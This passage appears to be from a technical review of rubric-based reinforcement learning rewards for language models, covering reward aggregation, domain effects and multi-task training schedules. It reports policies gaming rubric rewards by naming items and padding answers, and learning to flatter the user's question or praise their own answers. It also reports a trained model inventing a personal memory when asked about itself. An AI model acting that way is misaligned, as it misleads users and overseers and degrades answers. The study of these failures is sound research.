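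All of these benchmarks use rubrics, but people also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred GEAR's answer to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. Lv and colleagues note that these raters judged how well answers seemed to fit the rubric and did not check facts as medical or legal experts would. GEAR can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric, so it addresses only part of the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

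Other teams have used simpler rules to keep minor successes from hiding a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about images and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. *FACES* (2026), which covers emotional-support conversations, multiplies the reward by scores for the support strategy and the final response. In an offline comparison, the share of answer groups in which a critical failure had the highest advantage fell from 14.9% to 11.1%. The remaining cases show that multiplying scores doesn't solve the problem when the judge misses the failure or every answer in the group is poor.

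Even criteria with equal weights can influence the total reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score reflecting how confident they are. If the judge is very confident about spelling and unsure about safety, spelling will affect the total more. After rescaling to correct for this, the reward ranked all the answers to a prompt correctly 70.3% of the time, down from 75.3%, partly because the rescaling also magnified the judge's errors on difficult criteria.

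### Why writing improved

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated two of its edits in all four domains to see what each rubric rewards. One edit named a rubric item without discussing it, and the other added correct, relevant material that no criterion covers. The figures again show the change in the weighted-sum reward on a 100-point scale.

| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
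|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

This helps explain why medicine did worst. In medicine, the policy could earn points both by mentioning things briefly and by writing more. In science, longer explanations still earned points, but just naming an item didn't, because the criteria required derivations or specific results.

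Writing doesn't fit the pattern. Added material raised the reward more in writing than in science, and it reduced the share of texts that passed the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material by 37.5 points, the largest drop in any domain. Based on these measurements, one would expect training to make writing less appropriate. The team suggests that writing policies may work the new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end. But when the team tested both placements with roughly equal amounts of added text, placement made little difference to the reward in medicine and science, and the results for writing were unclear.

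Another possible explanation is that many writing tasks need longer texts. An extra paragraph can develop a character or complete a report, but a parent asking about a baby's fever has to read past it. The untrained model's appropriateness score was also lowest in writing, at 38.9, which left more room to improve. Neither explanation has been tested. The four general criteria don't measure originality or variety between stories, and Motwani and colleagues found that gains from a fixed rubric in fiction leveled off early.

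The rubrics also differed between domains. Science prompts had an average of 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32, with positive weights. The difference between science and the rest could therefore come from the rubrics as much as from the subject. But rubric length and the sign of the weights can't explain why appropriateness scores moved in opposite directions in medicine and writing, since both had long lists of positively weighted criteria.

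## Training on several kinds of task at once

The four-domain comparison used a separately trained policy for each subject, but people expect a single chatbot to write a story, discuss a symptom and keep to a word limit. Rubric training for one of these tasks can change how well the model does the others. Some of the side effects seen so far were small or favorable. QUBRIC raised scores on legal questions and lowered IFEval scores by less than 2 points, while the Autorubric run did not clearly change IFEval scores. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on research tasks also did better on tests of expert reasoning.

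These results concern skills that the training left out. A developer who wants to teach several skills must also decide whether to train them together or one after another.

### Constraints and creativity

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, gathered more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples, and called the resulting model Rubicon-preview. They chose the examples from a pool of more than 900,000, keeping those on which the model's answers before this training scored neither very high nor very low.

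When the team trained on strict constraints and open-ended creative tasks together, overall performance often fell. They call this the "seesaw effect" and think the two objectives conflict. They give scores only for training on each kind of task alone, not for joint training. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints. A model trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence.

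These losses could be forgetting. A policy trained only on creative prompts gets no reward for counting words, so it may get worse at it, and adding prompts with word limits should help. The figures therefore don't show that joint training must do worse, and could even be a reason to try it.

To address this, the team trained the model in two phases, which they describe as a pragmatic measure, not a definitive answer. The first phase taught the model to follow constraints, using programs and fixed rubrics. The second covered creative, social and other open-ended tasks, using reference answers and instance-specific rubrics.

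| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 77.8 | 81.9 | +4.1 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 | +4.5 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | 56.2 | 69.2 | +13.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 | +6.2 |
| IFEval | Exact constraints | 83.6 | 81.7 | −1.9 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 | +4.5 |
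| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 | +6.1 |

The average gain is 5.2 points, or 3.9 without Judgemark. Compared with creative training alone, the drop on IFEval shrank by about two thirds and the drop on Collie became a gain. Constraint training helped protect those skills, but without a joint run for comparison, it is unclear whether putting it first mattered.

None of the rubrics targeted mathematics or programming, and the effects there were mixed. Scores rose from 77.5 to 81.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and by 0.8 points on AIME 2025, but fell by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 4.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The AIME 2024 gain, which Huang and colleagues emphasize, amounts to little more than one problem out of 30, and the loss in programming was about as large. The average over five reasoning tests changed little, from 73.8 to 73.4.

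### Blocking flattery

In early runs that concentrated on a few skills, the policy quickly learned to earn rewards without improving its answers. The team looked through answers with unusually high rewards, found recurring tricks, and wrote a rubric against two of them. The rubric gives a reward of zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or contains praise for the answer itself, such as "a well-structured and comprehensive response". According to the team, this kept training stable for longer, though they don't report how often either trick occurred.

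The filter can't catch everything. One of the team's style rubrics rewards plain, restrained language and penalizes anything that sounds artificial. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the untrained model answered that it doesn't have such experiences and invited the user to reflect on their own. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, during which its body was "a symphony of ache". The language isn't plain, and the memory is made up. Inventing memories is fine in a short story, but here the habit has spread to a direct question about the chatbot itself.

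### Five domains trained separately

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided conflicting rewards by running reinforcement learning separately for each domain. Its collection of about 110,000 prompts is 27.1% medicine, 27.1% science, 20.9% instruction following, 15.9% writing and 9% general chat.

The same three-step procedure produced the rubrics for every domain. First, a model drafts criteria from the prompt and a sample answer, following general principles such as clarity and coverage. The system then merges drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reduce the effect of any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model uses two of the highest-scoring answers to add criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a difficult case efficiently. Even the large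 model Qwen3-235B scores only about 0.6 on average, so models still have room to improve on these rubrics.

The team started with Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to act as chatbots, and first trained them to imitate about 30,000 answers from all the domains. GPT-5.1 had written six answers to each prompt, and the team kept the best one if its rubric score was high enough. The team then trained the models with rubric rewards. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

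| Test | Base model | Imitation only | Rubric reward only | Both | Qwen's own chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 46.7 |
| LLMEval-Med | 50.3 | 67.3 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 70.2 |
| IFEval | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 85.6 |
| IFBench | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 28.2 |
| WritingBench | 44.9 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 63.6 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
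| GPQA-Diamond | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| ResearchQA | 54.9 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 65.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 21.0 |

The gains over the base model are very large partly because that model started out weak. The full recipe beat Qwen's own chat version, a fairer comparison, by 53.4 points on general chat and 22.6 on HealthBench, but by only 5.8 on fiction. Fiction was also the only test where the rubric reward alone did worse than imitation.

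The columns with rubric rewards combine scores from policies specialized in different domains, so they don't show that one model can reach all of them. The imitation stage covered all the domains together, and every score rose. But a base model has few chat skills to lose, so this is weak evidence against a seesaw effect in reinforcement learning.

The medical scores need particular caution because Mahmoud et al. and Ryu et al. trained models on medical prompts from this collection, and judges who weren't given a rubric mostly preferred the models without this training.

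Rubric quality made a large difference to the scores. Li and colleagues trained on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, once with the original rubrics and once with rubrics from their own procedure. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones.

### Combining rubric scores with exact checks

Developers can combine the two kinds of reward in one run by assigning one of them to each prompt. For example, a program can score the mathematics answers and a judge can score the essays. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if essays score 0.7 on average and mathematics answers 0.4, although the spread of the scores does matter.

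Suppose half of the answers to a mathematics problem are right. Their rewards are 0 and 1, so each is 0.5 from the average. Now suppose that several equally good essays are scored on k equally weighted criteria, and that the judge gets each verdict wrong with an independent probability e. The judge's mistakes alone give the scores a standard deviation of

√( e(1 − e) / k )

With 20 criteria and a 5% error rate, the judge's random mistakes alone give rubric scores a standard deviation of about 0.05. Standard GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the typical advantage is about 1 in both the rubric-scored group and the math group. The policy then learns as strongly from the judge's mistakes as from the difference between correct and incorrect math answers.

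Leaving out the division reduces this noise to a tenth of the mathematics signal. But it weakens the signal from essays that really differ by 0.05 just as much, so mathematics would dominate the training. Neither version distinguishes small real differences from random ones. Averaging repeated verdicts, as in the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, would help.

Another approach is to combine different rewards for a single answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses

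reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

where the last three scores cover the output format, citation quality and use of search tools. The rubric has the largest weight, but its influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.04 for rubric scores and 0.20 for citation scores, the rubric contributes a spread of 0.02 to the reward and the citations 0.04. The citations then have twice the influence, with less than half the weight.

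The weights can also change during training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) steadily lowers the weight of an overall quality score. Other methods adjust weights when objectives conflict, but *Focal Reward* (2026) notes that they mostly balance broad objectives rather than individual criteria.

Exact checks can also be part of the rubric. Li and colleagues have a program check criteria such as word counts and a judge check the rest. Each verdict is 0 or 1, and all the verdicts go into one weighted average. Yu and colleagues divide the criteria the same way for questions about images. For an exact criterion, their system extracts the relevant part of the answer and a program checks it.

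Verdicts on the same scale can still differ in reliability. For example, a rubric might give equal weight to a word limit, which a program checks, and a friendly tone, which a judge assesses with a balanced accuracy of 75%. Meeting the word limit raises the reward by the full weight, but becoming friendly raises it by only half as much on average, because 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The policy therefore has a stronger incentive to meet the word limit, despite the equal weights.

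Li and colleagues found that noisy criteria can be worse than none. Adding negative criteria, which penalize mistakes, lowered their model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's low accuracy on those criteria. They therefore trained with positive criteria only. This removed a source of noise, but also the kind of criterion that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be scarce in medical rubrics. HealthBench scores would not fully reflect this loss, since most of the benchmark's weight rewards content. Even with only positive criteria, replacing the gpt-oss-120B judge with a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 60.3.

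### Rubric rewards in released models

On its web page for Kimi K2, a July 2025 model that anyone can download, Moonshot AI describes combining verifiable and non-verifiable tasks as the key challenge in general reinforcement learning. To prepare training data, the company had a judge check simulated sessions of tool use against a rubric for each task and keep only the good ones.

K2 trained on exact checks for mathematics, programming and many constraints. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own answers using several sets of rubrics. One set describes general values such as clarity, another blocks known tricks, and a third, written by people, covers particular kinds of instruction. The rules against tricks forbid opening praise and explanations of why the answer is good. Rubicon's filter targets nearly the same two faults.

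Moonshot's developers kept training K2 as a judge using results from tasks whose answers could be checked exactly, hoping this would also improve its judgments on subjective tasks. To limit forgetting, they mixed in selected high-quality examples during reinforcement learning. They also set a maximum answer length for each type of task.

K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2 and 54.5% on its difficult prompts. These scores describe the finished model, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. The developers acknowledge that the model may sound too certain when a question has no clear answer, because the rubrics favor clear, decisive answers and discourage disclaimers. Discouraging disclaimers makes everyday chat more pleasant but could make medical advice worse.

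DeepSeek combined the tasks differently in DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company first trained a specialist model for each domain, then trained a single general model on examples the specialists generated. The general model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

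That last stage covered reasoning, tool use and general requests. Reasoning and tool-use tasks had rule-based rewards, while a judge scored general requests using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with widely spread rewards have more influence. DeepSeek also found that domains need penalties of different strengths for moving away from the starting model. Mathematics sometimes did best with no penalty, but in the four-domain study a strong one prevented most of the harm in medicine.

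DeepSeek states that training on the tasks together balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting that often occurs when training proceeds in stages. Huang and colleagues trained their model, Rubicon, in stages because joint training had worked badly. These findings may be compatible, since DeepSeek's model had already learned from specialist models in every domain before the joint stage, while Rubicon started from an ordinary chat model and used only about 5,000 examples. Neither team reports scores for both schedules on the same model and data, which a developer would need to choose between them.
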